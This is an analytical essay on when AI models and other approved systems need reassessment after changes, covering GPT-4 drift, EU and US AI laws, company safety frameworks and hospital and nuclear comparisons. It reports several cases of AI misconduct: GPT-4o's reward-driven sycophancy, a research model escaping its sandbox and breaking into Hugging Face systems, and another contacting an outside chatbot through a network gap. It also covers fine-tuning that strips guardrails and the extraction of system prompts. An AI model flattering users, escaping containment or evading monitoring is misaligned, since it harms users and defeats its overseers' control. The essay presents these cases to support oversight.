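*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), an early attempt to measure such changes, shows how easily a test can mislead. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, which OpenAI let customers request by date. In the first version of the paper, the researchers gave each model 500 numbers and asked whether each was prime. The March model got 97.6% right and the June model 2.4%. On 50 simple programming problems, the share of answers that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become much less capable.

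In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected that the study had confused behaviour with ability. All 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100% without doing any arithmetic, and one that always answered "composite" would have scored zero. The programming result arose because the June version put formatting marks around its code, which the test counted as errors.

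Chen, Zaharia and Zou then revised the paper, adding 500 composite numbers to the test. The March version scored 84% and the June version 51%, about as good as guessing. They attributed part of the drop to the June version often ignoring an instruction to reason step by step. When they removed the formatting marks from the code, 70% of the June answers were usable, more than in March.

As the critics said, the first results did not prove a loss of ability, but a company whose software fed GPT-4's code straight into another program would still have had a broken product in June. A customer therefore has to test the whole product, including the format of the answers, with the prompts it uses. The customer should also try other prompts to find out whether the model has lost an ability, because a small change in wording may restore the old performance.

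### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, a behaviour its tests did not measure. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. This behaviour could be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis.

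The fault came from training. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores the model's answers using several reward signals. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

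Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a user presents a poor business plan, and the model can either criticise it honestly or flatter the user. The last two columns give the total reward when thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings make up 20% or 50% of the score.

| Answer | Main signal | Thumbs rating | Total at 20% | Total at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest criticism | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
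| Flattery | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

At 20%, training favours honesty. At 50%, it favours flattery, although neither answer has changed and the main signal still prefers the honest one.

OpenAI's automated tests of the combined model's mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI had tests for some other kinds of misbehaviour, but used them more to track progress than to stop a launch. In an A/B test, which compares two versions on live traffic, the small share of users given the model seemed to like it.

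Some of the expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch, reported that it "felt" slightly off. Several were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI went with the favourable numbers over the testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call".

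OpenAI's A/B test was weaker evidence than it appeared because it relied partly on thumbs ratings, and the update had trained the model to earn thumbs-up. A model that had learned to please people would do well on such a test. Testing ten times as many users would have made the result more precise but would not have fixed this problem. OpenAI needed a different measurement, such as how often the model endorsed a plainly bad plan.

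OpenAI handled the withdrawal better than the release. By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring, it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The restoration took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable.

OpenAI promised to block launches over problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even subtle updates with their known limitations. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the model's behaviour clearly went against the company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI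 therefore had a written requirement that it had not turned into a test.

### What customers can do

A business that builds on a hosted model can often pin it by requesting a dated version instead of the latest one. This stops the supplier from substituting a new model without notice, but the serving software and the supplier's safety filters can still change. In 2025, serving faults changed Claude's answers without any change to the weights. People who use a chatbot through an app usually cannot pin the model.

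A customer therefore needs an acceptance test, a fixed set of its own tasks with pass marks chosen in advance. It should run the test before adopting a new version, and run a shorter one every week on the pinned version to catch changes in the supplier's systems. A hospital that uses a model to summarise records, for instance, would count omitted allergies and invented diagnoses, because a supplier's general benchmark scores do not show how often either occurs in the hospital's summaries.

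Pinning only postpones the problem, because suppliers retire old versions. By 2025, Anthropic's published policy was to give customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Suppose the maker of the invented X-ray tool rents a language model to turn each finding into a draft report. It wants to show that a replacement's rate of acceptable reports is at most 2 percentage points below the old model's. If the two models' results differ on 16% of cases, as they did for two Llama versions in Cacioli's study, the maker needs about 2,550 cases. At three minutes a draft, reading both drafts for every case would take one radiologist 255 hours, or more than six weeks.

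That just fits within 60 days. If the replacement also needs a new 510(k), which the FDA aims to review within 90 days, testing and review together would take about 135 days. The maker would then have to switch the feature off for about 75 days, or longer if the FDA had questions. The maker could save about three weeks by having staff check the old model's drafts before any retirement notice arrives. An authorised change control plan could avoid the FDA's review, but only if it covered a change of model.

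An exit plan sets out what the customer will do if no acceptable replacement is ready. The customer could test a second supplier's model in advance, go back to having radiologists write the reports, or run an open-weight model on its own computers, where no supplier can retire it. The last option gives the most control, but the customer must fix security flaws itself and may have to accept a weaker model. The contract should also set notice periods and require the supplier to announce changes to filters as well as to models. A small customer may not have the bargaining power to get these terms.

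### Legal triggers for a new assessment

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's general-purpose AI model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Its duties as a provider then cover only the modification. If the company cannot find out how much computing power the original took, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for the most powerful class of model and a third of 10²³ for others.

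A third is a great deal of computing. The number of operations needed to train a language model is roughly

6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, so the one-third threshold is 2 × 10²⁴. If a customer trains the model further on 100 million tokens of its own documents, that takes 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, about 1/33,000 of the threshold. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications would currently meet it.

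Small modifications can still greatly affect a model's safety. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi and colleagues, 2023) describes how training OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on only ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, removed its safety guardrails. The EU threshold may be a sensible way to decide who must write documentation for a whole model, but it is almost no help in judging whether a modified model is safe. If the modifier sells a product for a high-risk use, the separate rules on high-risk systems still apply.

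Developers of the most powerful models can follow the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which commits them to sending regulators a report on each model's serious risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, issued in May 2026, describes how the company applies the Code. OpenAI will update a model's report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined". Its examples are further training that materially changes what the model can do, new uses or integrations that increase the risk, and a serious incident. The Code also expects developers to finish reassessing the risks before they release a deliberate change of this kind.

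For its most capable models, OpenAI will also decide every six months whether the report needs updating. It considers this unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. The first exception is too generous, because a model can become less safe without becoming more capable, as GPT-4o did in April 2025. However, a model update like that might fall outside this system. OpenAI's framework covers cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but it defines manipulation mainly in terms of influence campaigns and describes its approach to that risk as exploratory.

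California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model of this size or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law does not define "substantially modified", but developers with annual revenue above $500 million must explain in a published framework how they decide whether a modification is substantial. OpenAI's framework for this purpose sets out triggers for its EU reports and for lighter tests but does not define the phrase, so an outsider would struggle to use it to show that OpenAI had missed a required report.

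Lawmakers amended New York's RAISE Act to follow California's approach more closely, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*), whereas California generally allows 15 days. Neither deadline would have applied to GPT-4o's flattery, because it would not meet the definition of a critical safety incident.

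Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026). A developer that updated its model as often as OpenAI updated GPT-4o would release about five major updates between audits. An auditor could help most by picking several of these updates and checking how the company decided whether each needed a new assessment, including updates it judged too small to need one.

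| Rule | Trigger | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| EU guideline for modifiers | More than a third of the original training computation | Cheap training that removes safeguards |
| EU Code of Practice | The reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold | Harmful behaviour outside the listed risks |
| California, SB 53 | A new or "substantially modified" model | Changes the developer considers insubstantial |
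| New York, RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | A gradual decline with no such incident |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The annual audit, from 2028 | Faults released and withdrawn between audits, unless the auditor samples them |

### Triggers in the companies' own frameworks

Developers began writing their own triggers for reassessment before these laws existed. In 2024 Anthropic's policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better methods) or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Google DeepMind aimed to test after a sixfold increase or three months of fine-tuning. The time limits were useful for catching small improvements that add up.

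Many companies also rely on capability thresholds, which describe dangerous things a model might be able to do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found such thresholds in nine developers' policies. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reached the "High" level needed adequate safeguards before release, and one that reached "Critical" needed them during development as well. Capability thresholds are better in principle than compute thresholds because they apply however the model acquired the ability, but they work only if someone re-tests the model after each change that could affect its capabilities.

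OpenAI's framework allows but does not require "lighter-touch" tests between full assessments, for example when the company releases an updated model or suspects that the risk has changed. A better policy would require a short test for every update and use the result to decide whether a full assessment is necessary.

Companies can also change the thresholds themselves. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI overhauled its framework in August 2026 after concluding that the original, written mostly in 2023, was obsolete for models that can hack autonomously. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month, lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Some revision is necessary because nobody in 2023 could have foreseen exactly what these models would do. But if a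 developer raises a threshold and a later model stays below it, readers cannot conclude that the risk has stayed the same. A company should therefore assess the first model after a change against both the old and new thresholds.

A developer can also withdraw a commitment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces campaigner Nathan Calvin's complaint that the third version of Anthropic's policy abandoned its promise to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Calvin also objected that a separate framework, which Anthropic wrote to comply with the law, has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. That may be true, but customers and regulators cannot rely on a commitment that the company is free to withdraw.

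### OpenAI's staged reviews and safety cases

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, adds a review trigger that applies even when the model has not changed. According to a detailed summary in Japanese, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal use and external release, with a safety review of the model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage.

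In the research stage, the model runs in a sealed environment without internet access, because OpenAI does not yet trust training alone to prevent harm. When staff start using the model for real work, it may have access to the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. The model's weights can be identical in both stages, but OpenAI rightly treats the move as a large change in risk. Before the move, the company tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions, and replays records of real programming work to see how it behaves. Before public release, the company runs more tests, with outside testers for the most capable models, and reviews the alarms from internal use.

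OpenAI tightened these rules after one of its research models escaped its test environment in July 2026 and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Then, on 20 September, a model in training used a gap in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the job for two and a half hours. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it found the cause and added two independent barriers. OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but people may take much longer to decide to give that order.

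OpenAI also wants to make a safety case for the training process. Its September 2026 paper, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that matching the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

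This makes old evidence much harder to reuse. A more capable model may defeat a safeguard that worked on the previous one, so a frontier developer has fewer results that stay valid after retraining, as the X-ray tool's timing test did. OpenAI's governance framework does require the company to record foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk would no longer apply. Attaching a monitor to each condition, as the safety researchers discussed earlier propose, would give the company a practical way to know when to reopen the case.

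### Outside review of developers' safety claims

Developers have an interest in the conclusions of their own safety cases, so outside reviewers have begun to examine the arguments. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

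The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. They based their review only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote, though it redacted nothing.

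The reason for the low rating matters more for future updates than the rating itself. If the models were safe because they were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, every more capable model weakens that argument. Strong safeguards would be a better basis for the next version, provided they still worked on it. In 2025, Anthropic claimed that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to later models within a stated scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Such a scope resembles a change control plan. If the assurance depends on limited capability, the scope has to exclude any appreciably more capable model.

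Reviews also take time. METR published its opinion 97 days after the date the report covered, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5 in between. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over just one month. Such studies can reveal weaknesses in a company's methods, but they cannot serve as approval for a model released after they end.

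METR keeps track of which version of a safety argument it has reviewed. For Claude Opus 4.6, it assessed two versions of Anthropic's report, dated 11 February and 3 March 2026, and published the differences between its reviews. METR (2026) committed to reviewing the report again if the public version contained changes that affected its opinion. This applies configuration management to the safety argument, which can change even when the model does not.

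Outside evaluators' access is improving. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff almost the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team, and that Anthropic had no right to veto their published analysis. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced similar work in November with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce.

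Giving evaluators more access does not always give the public more evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from automated AI research was low for the company's July models, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. For a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers advance faster. The reason is understandable, but readers have to take METR's judgement partly on trust.

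Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not yet make standardised safety claims that an outsider could verify or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. An audit can establish whether a company followed its own process, but this provides little assurance if the process would not detect the danger.

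### Changes that leave the version label alone

When OpenAI edited GPT-4o's system prompt on 27 April 2025, it changed the model's behaviour for millions of people without any training computation. The change to Grok's prompt also altered behaviour without training. After OpenAI's rollback, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the old and new prompts and found differences that could explain the flattery, but OpenAI blamed training. OpenAI had changed the prompt and restored the old weights within about two days, so outsiders could not cleanly separate the two effects.

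Tools can change what a model can do. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI placed its Astra model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the first model to reach it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that "with the right tools and access", Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. The rating therefore describes the model together with its tools and access. The number of copies also matters. OpenAI cites its use of 10,000 agents on a single mathematical problem as an example of why research needs stricter controls than ordinary use.

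Changes to safeguards are the easiest to overlook, because a model may work normally without its safeguards. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests, and raised its earlier estimate of one chemical and biological risk as a result. Suppose a classifier screens 10,000 dangerous requests a month, blocks 99% and lets 100 through. If an engineer accidentally disconnects it from a service that handles 5% of the requests, all 500 requests to that service get through, plus 95 of the others. The total rises almost sixfold, to 595, while the model's weights, version name and training computation stay the same.

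Compute thresholds are still a reasonable way to select which models need the most attention, because a developer can calculate training compute before training starts and a regulator can check it without agreeing on what counts as dangerous behaviour. To decide when an approved model needs another review, a developer should instead run a fixed set of tests whenever any part of the baseline changes, including the filters and who has access. It should also check directly that each safeguard is switched on everywhere it is meant to be, since ordinary tests of the model would not have found the missing classifier.

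Customers need a version of the same record. In 2023 OpenAI began returning a "system fingerprint" with some answers, a short code that changed when OpenAI altered the configuration behind the model. A customer could use a new code as a signal to rerun its acceptance test, but could not tell from the code what had changed. A supplier could publish a short note for each code saying whether the weights, prompt, filters or serving software had changed, without revealing their contents.

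## Finding the gaps that current regimes share

Systems other than chatbots can also change while keeping the same version label. The rules for X-ray tools, aircraft and cars differ in many ways, but much the same kinds of change can go unreviewed under all of them.

### Five questions to ask

An assessor can test any regime, including a company's internal policy, with five questions. Each question has a practical check, because a written duty may not work in practice, as xAI's review of prompt changes showed.

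1. Do small permitted changes add up unseen? Run the original acceptance test on the version now in use, and compare the result with the one in the approval file.
2. Does anything trigger a review when only the world changes? Pick a real change, such as a new scanner, and find out who had to act on it and by what date.
3. Who answers when separately approved systems interact? Trace one system's output to every other system that uses it, and ask for the name of the person responsible for the combination.
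4. Can the approval holder see changes made by suppliers and users? Take the latest such change and find out how soon the holder heard about it.
5. Can the regulator inspect the current configuration, and has it the staff to do so? Choose one installed system and ask the regulator what it is running today.

The table gives brief answers for five regimes.

| Question | Medical (FDA) | Aviation | Vehicles (UN) | EU high-risk AI | General-purpose models |
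|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do small changes add up? | Less likely under a change plan, where makers should compare with the original | Possible, since manufacturers approve minor changes | Possible, since makers judge each update first | Possible, with no cumulative test | Possible between full assessments |
| What if only the world changes? | Monitoring may lead to a recall, but clearance does not expire | Incident reports can lead to mandatory fixes | Makers must monitor automated cars once the new rules apply | Certificates expire, but self-assessed systems have none | New uses or incidents can reopen a risk report |
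| Who answers for interactions? | Each maker for its own device | The manufacturer, within the aircraft | The maker, within the vehicle | Unclear | Usually the customer who combines the systems |
| Can the holder see others' changes? | Only if suppliers and hospitals report them | Mostly | Its own software, but not every repair | Depends on contracts | Rarely |
| Can the regulator inspect? | The maker's records, but rarely the installed version | Yes, relying heavily on the manufacturer | Yes, with the maker's records | Yes, once the rules apply | To some extent in the EU, less elsewhere |

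Aviation handles interactions between systems best because one company is responsible for the whole aircraft. Hospitals and offices usually buy their systems separately and connect them, so nobody has approved the combination.

Most of the regimes rely on the maker to notice bio-creep, which the row on small changes covers. The same weakness exists outside these five regimes, since Lugo and Davis found no clear triggers for re-authorisation in US defence policy.

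Regulators also need enough inspectors to use their legal powers of inspection. If the FDA wanted to check the installed configuration of each of the 1,614 AI devices on its list once a year, and each check took one person five days, it would need about 37 full-time inspectors, assuming 220 working days a year. Checking a random tenth of the devices each year would take about four inspectors, and makers would not know in advance which devices the FDA would choose.

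### A permitted update that upsets other systems

Schnurr's CERRE paper on modified systems describes a hypothetical hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors. Each has passed its own conformity assessment and works acceptably alone, but some rely on the others' results.

| System | What it does | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Estimates each patient's risk of a major complication, or of death within 30 days, before surgery | Test results and health records |
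| B | Suggests how much anaesthetic to give during the operation | Vital signs and A's rating, with more caution for high-risk patients |
| C | Warns ward staff if a patient deteriorates afterwards | Vital signs and A's risk class, with tighter alarm limits for high-risk patients and looser ones for low-risk patients |
| D | Helps allocate beds and plan discharges | C's estimate of the chance of deterioration |

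The vendor of System A recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The vendor declared this kind of update in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification under the AI Act. However, B and C may now receive ratings outside the range on which their vendors validated them. C may therefore perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

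Schnurr gives no figures, but invented ones show how this can happen. Suppose 10,000 patients have surgery each year. The old version of A overestimated the risk for elderly patients, and the new one correctly moves 1,000 of them from the high-risk class to the low-risk class. Of these 1,000, 40 will deteriorate on the ward. C detects 90% of such patients with its tight limits and 70% with its loose ones, so it now misses 12 of the 40 instead of 4.

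A's ratings have improved, but the patients are worse off. C's vendor chose the loose limits by studying the patients whom the old version of A rated low-risk, and few of them were elderly. B may also become less cautious with the same 1,000 patients. If C's estimates fall as well, D may recommend sending some of these patients home too soon.

It is hard to say who should have prevented this. A's vendor followed its plan, and C's vendor changed nothing. The hospital connected the systems, but it may not know how C uses the risk classes. Schnurr leaves open how to apply "substantial modification" here and how to divide responsibility. Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers to include interactions with other AI systems in their monitoring "where relevant", but A's vendor may not know that the hospital has bought C.

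Telling the regulator might not help either. Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* points out that EU device law requires manufacturers to inform their notified body of changes to approved products. But A's notified body could examine the update thoroughly and still have no reason to contact the vendors of B and C.

The hospital is in the best position to catch the problem, because it alone knows how all four systems connect. Before accepting the update, it could run last year's patient records through both versions of A and count how many patients change class. It would find the 1,000 reclassified patients without waiting for anyone to deteriorate. It could then keep sending the old ratings to B and C until their vendors had tested the new ones.

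This would mean running two versions of A for a while, and A's vendor would have to allow it. A small hospital might also lack the staff. Even so, whoever connects two approved systems should be responsible for testing the connection, and the vendors should have to supply the information needed to test it.

### Suppliers and users out of sight

The hospital can list its four vendors, but *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) describes products whose makers cannot easily find out who supplies all the parts. Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the suppliers will give. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

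A written agreement works well between two companies that deal with each other directly. But a company that uses a model through a cloud service may have a contract with the cloud company and none with the model's developer or the firm that supplied data for further training. Some of these inputs stay the same for years, while a collection of documents that the system searches may change every day.

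AI agents, which can use other software to carry out a task, make this harder. An agent might consult a search engine or another web service that its provider did not specifically choose. The owner of that service may not know a high-risk system is using it, so the two companies are unlikely to have an agreement. Many web services are free to use, but few have an open-source licence, so the exemption would not normally cover them. Schnurr considers it an open question whether the duty should apply to them.

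Because a contract with every website an agent might visit would be unworkable, the provider could instead restrict the agent to a list of services, record what each one returns, and test what the agent does when a service returns wrong information or is unavailable. This would make the agent less flexible, which is a reasonable trade-off if the agent helps decide who gets a job or a loan.

*EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that European Parliament officials provisionally agreed in March to extend the duty to cooperate to providers of general-purpose models and to penalise breaches. This was a position for negotiations with member states, not the final law. Schnurr warns that suppliers may refuse to serve high-risk uses if they find their obligations uncertain or excessive, or fear for their trade secrets. A hospital could then lose access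 to a useful model.

### Notices and shared registers

A duty to notify dependent users would have helped in the hospital case, but only if the notice contained the right information. C's vendor would have known to run its tests again if it had learned that 10% of patients in a fixed set of past records change risk class, whereas "improved accuracy for elderly patients" sounds like good news. Vendors can calculate that percentage without revealing how their models work.

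The main burden falls on the people who read the notices. A hospital with 40 AI systems, each updated monthly, would receive 480 notices a year, or about nine a week, and its staff might soon stop reading them carefully. Vendors should therefore send an urgent notice only when the meaning or distribution of a system's results has changed, and list other changes in a log.

A shared register could reach users whom the vendor does not know. Providers will have to register many high-risk systems in a central EU database, but registration alone will not show whether a particular hospital has modified its copy. More generally, *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) finds that the AI Act relies on many organisations learning from one another, but that the arrangements for this lack a clearly defined technical basis for passing information between them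 at scale.

As a first step, every incident report could include the exact version of each system involved, including those that supplied inputs. If 50 hospitals each had one unexplained failure of System C in a year, each might attribute it to chance. A register would show whether the failures began when the hospitals installed the new version of System A.

Such a register would be expensive to maintain because someone would have to check the entries and remove duplicates. Attackers could also use it to find hospitals running vulnerable software. The public version could give totals by product and version, and only regulators and affected vendors could see the locations.

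### Finding the changes that add up

Comparing each version with the original baseline takes only minutes on a few hundred old images, but keeping the old test relevant is harder. A tool may still find 90% of patients on images from a scanner that no hospital now uses. The maker therefore needs two results, one on the old images to detect gradual decline and one on current images to measure how the tool performs today.

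An independent auditor can check a sample of the changes that the maker classed as harmless, as may happen when Illinois begins requiring annual audits. If 5% of those decisions were wrong, a random sample of *n* would contain at least one mistake with probability

1 − 0.95ⁿ

For a 95% chance of finding one, the auditor needs to review about 60 decisions, which would take 30 days at half a day each. An audit of ten would find none 60% of the time, and the maker could then present it as a clean result.

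The auditor also has to recognise a wrong decision, which takes technical knowledge and access to the systems. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor may prefer one that asks few difficult questions. Regulators could reduce this problem by choosing the auditor or the sample, while still charging the company for the audit.

### Periodic reviews of nuclear plants

The nuclear industry has long experience of reviewing approved systems even when nobody proposes a change. Many countries require a periodic safety review of each power plant, typically every ten years. *Periodic Safety Review of Nuclear Power Plants*, a draft guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency, explains why this interval is suitable. Over ten years, the combined effect of modifications may reduce safety, equipment may age, experienced staff may leave, and the area around the plant may change. Safety standards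 and scientific knowledge are likely to develop.

The plant's operator agrees the scope and standards of the review with the regulator, then carries it out. The guide divides the work into 14 "safety factors", which include the plant's design, the actual condition of its equipment, hazards, human factors and experience from elsewhere. The operator compares the plant with current standards and checks that the basis for its licence is still valid. It then considers all the findings together, because weaknesses in different areas may make one another worse. The review should take no more than three years, and later reviews should normally be quicker.

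These reviews supplement the routine checks on individual modifications. The draft also advises against tying the interval between reviews to the plant's refuelling schedule. A similar rule would suit AI, because a maker should not be able to postpone a review by delaying its next release.

Ten years would be far too long for most learning systems, because a product with monthly updates would go through 120 versions between reviews. The X-ray tool's limit of five updates or three years is more suitable, provided the review also covers the hospital's scanners, its staff and any systems that use the tool's results.

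Regular reviews can miss the main danger, as they did at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The plant's designers assumed a maximum flood level of 3.1 metres, the height a tsunami from Chile had reached at a nearby port in 1960. Regulations issued in 2003 required reviews every ten years, but according to the IAEA's report on the accident, the reviews did not have to re-examine external hazards such as tsunamis.

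The operator, TEPCO, did recalculate the flood levels. One set of calculations produced higher levels than the original design had assumed, and TEPCO took some measures that later proved insufficient. A trial calculation with a newer earthquake model then predicted a flood similar to the one that struck in March 2011. TEPCO was still evaluating this result when the tsunami came, and had added no further protection.

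The reviews left out an important hazard, and TEPCO did not act on the new estimate in time. These failures mattered more than the ten-year interval between reviews. A review of a learning system should therefore re-examine every assumption about the system's surroundings. If new evidence contradicts one of them, the review should set a deadline for temporary protection, even while experts are still debating the evidence.

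Japan's regulator was poorly equipped to compensate for these weaknesses. The law fixed the type and frequency of its inspections, and an international mission in 2007 found that inspectors could visit only at certain times and did not have free access. Japan created a new regulator after the accident and aligned its periodic reviews with the agency's standards in 2013.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did not adopt periodic safety reviews, partly because it already had inspectors based at each plant and programmes for finding problems common to many plants. It maintains that these do the same job. The draft guide accepts such alternatives if they are thorough enough. Inspectors who are always on site can find a problem years before the next periodic review, but AI regulators would need many more technical staff to inspect continuously.

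### Whether re-approval costs too much

Critics of frequent re-approval argue that it delays improvements, including safety fixes. Schnurr warns that too broad a definition of substantial modification could discourage companies from improving their systems, for fear of having to repeat the whole process. The cost can also favour large firms. If a review costs €100,000, a maker with 1,000 hospital customers pays €100 per hospital, while a new competitor with ten pays €10,000 per hospital.

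European medical-device law provides some evidence for this view. *Medical devices* (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026) reports that an official evaluation found unnecessary costs, administrative bottlenecks and delays in patients' access to devices. The EU has repeatedly postponed deadlines under the law, partly to avoid shortages and partly to give manufacturers and notified bodies time to catch up, according to RAPS's *EU Commission proposes major reforms to MDR*. An approval system with too few assessors can delay safe products as well as dangerous ones.

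According to EU Reporter's *EU moves to fix failing medical and in vitro device rules* (2025), the European Commission expects its proposed reform of device law, which would also introduce change plans, to save €3.3 billion a year, including €2.4 billion in administrative costs. The Commission's estimate of its own proposal covers the whole reform and every kind of medical device, so it gives little indication of the cost of re-approving AI updates.

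The reform would remove the five-year limit on most device certificates. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 Proposal to Simplify the Medical and In Vitro Diagnostic* (2025) describes this as a key demand of the device industry. Notified bodies would still carry out periodic reviews in proportion to the risk, but it was unclear how often. The UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum* explains that they could also set an expiry date for a particular certificate if they had good reason. Frequent software changes and dependence on local data would be good reasons, so notified bodies should use this power for many learning systems if the proposal becomes law.

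Regulation can be excessive in some places and have gaps in others. For example, a manufacturer may have to submit the same documents twice while nobody tests how its product works with another company's. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025) lists high compliance costs, overstretched notified bodies and unclear responsibilities between suppliers among the criticisms of the AI Act.

The best reply to the critics is that regulators can match the review to the risk, and the X-ray tool shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a repair would raise its sensitivity from 85% back to 90%. During a 90-day review, the unrepaired tool would miss nine extra patients at one hospital, or 900 at 100 hospitals. On the other hand, a bad update that lowers sensitivity by five points harms about 13 patients per hospital before monitoring detects it. If *p* is the share of updates that are bad, and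 a review would stop all of them, waiting prevents more harm than it causes when

13*p* > 9(1 − *p*)

This is true only if more than about 41% of such repairs are bad. Suppose instead that an optional update would raise sensitivity by just half a point. During a 90-day wait for it, each hospital would miss 0.9 more patients, so the review is worthwhile if more than about 6.5% of such updates are bad. Real reviews miss some bad updates, which raises both thresholds. An urgent repair to the X-ray tool, like one to a robotaxi, should therefore normally go out first and get a full review afterwards.

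Regulators can also reduce the burden on small firms without lowering the standard. If public money paid for the independently held test images suggested earlier, small firms would not have to collect their own, and the regulator could compare products on images from the same patients.
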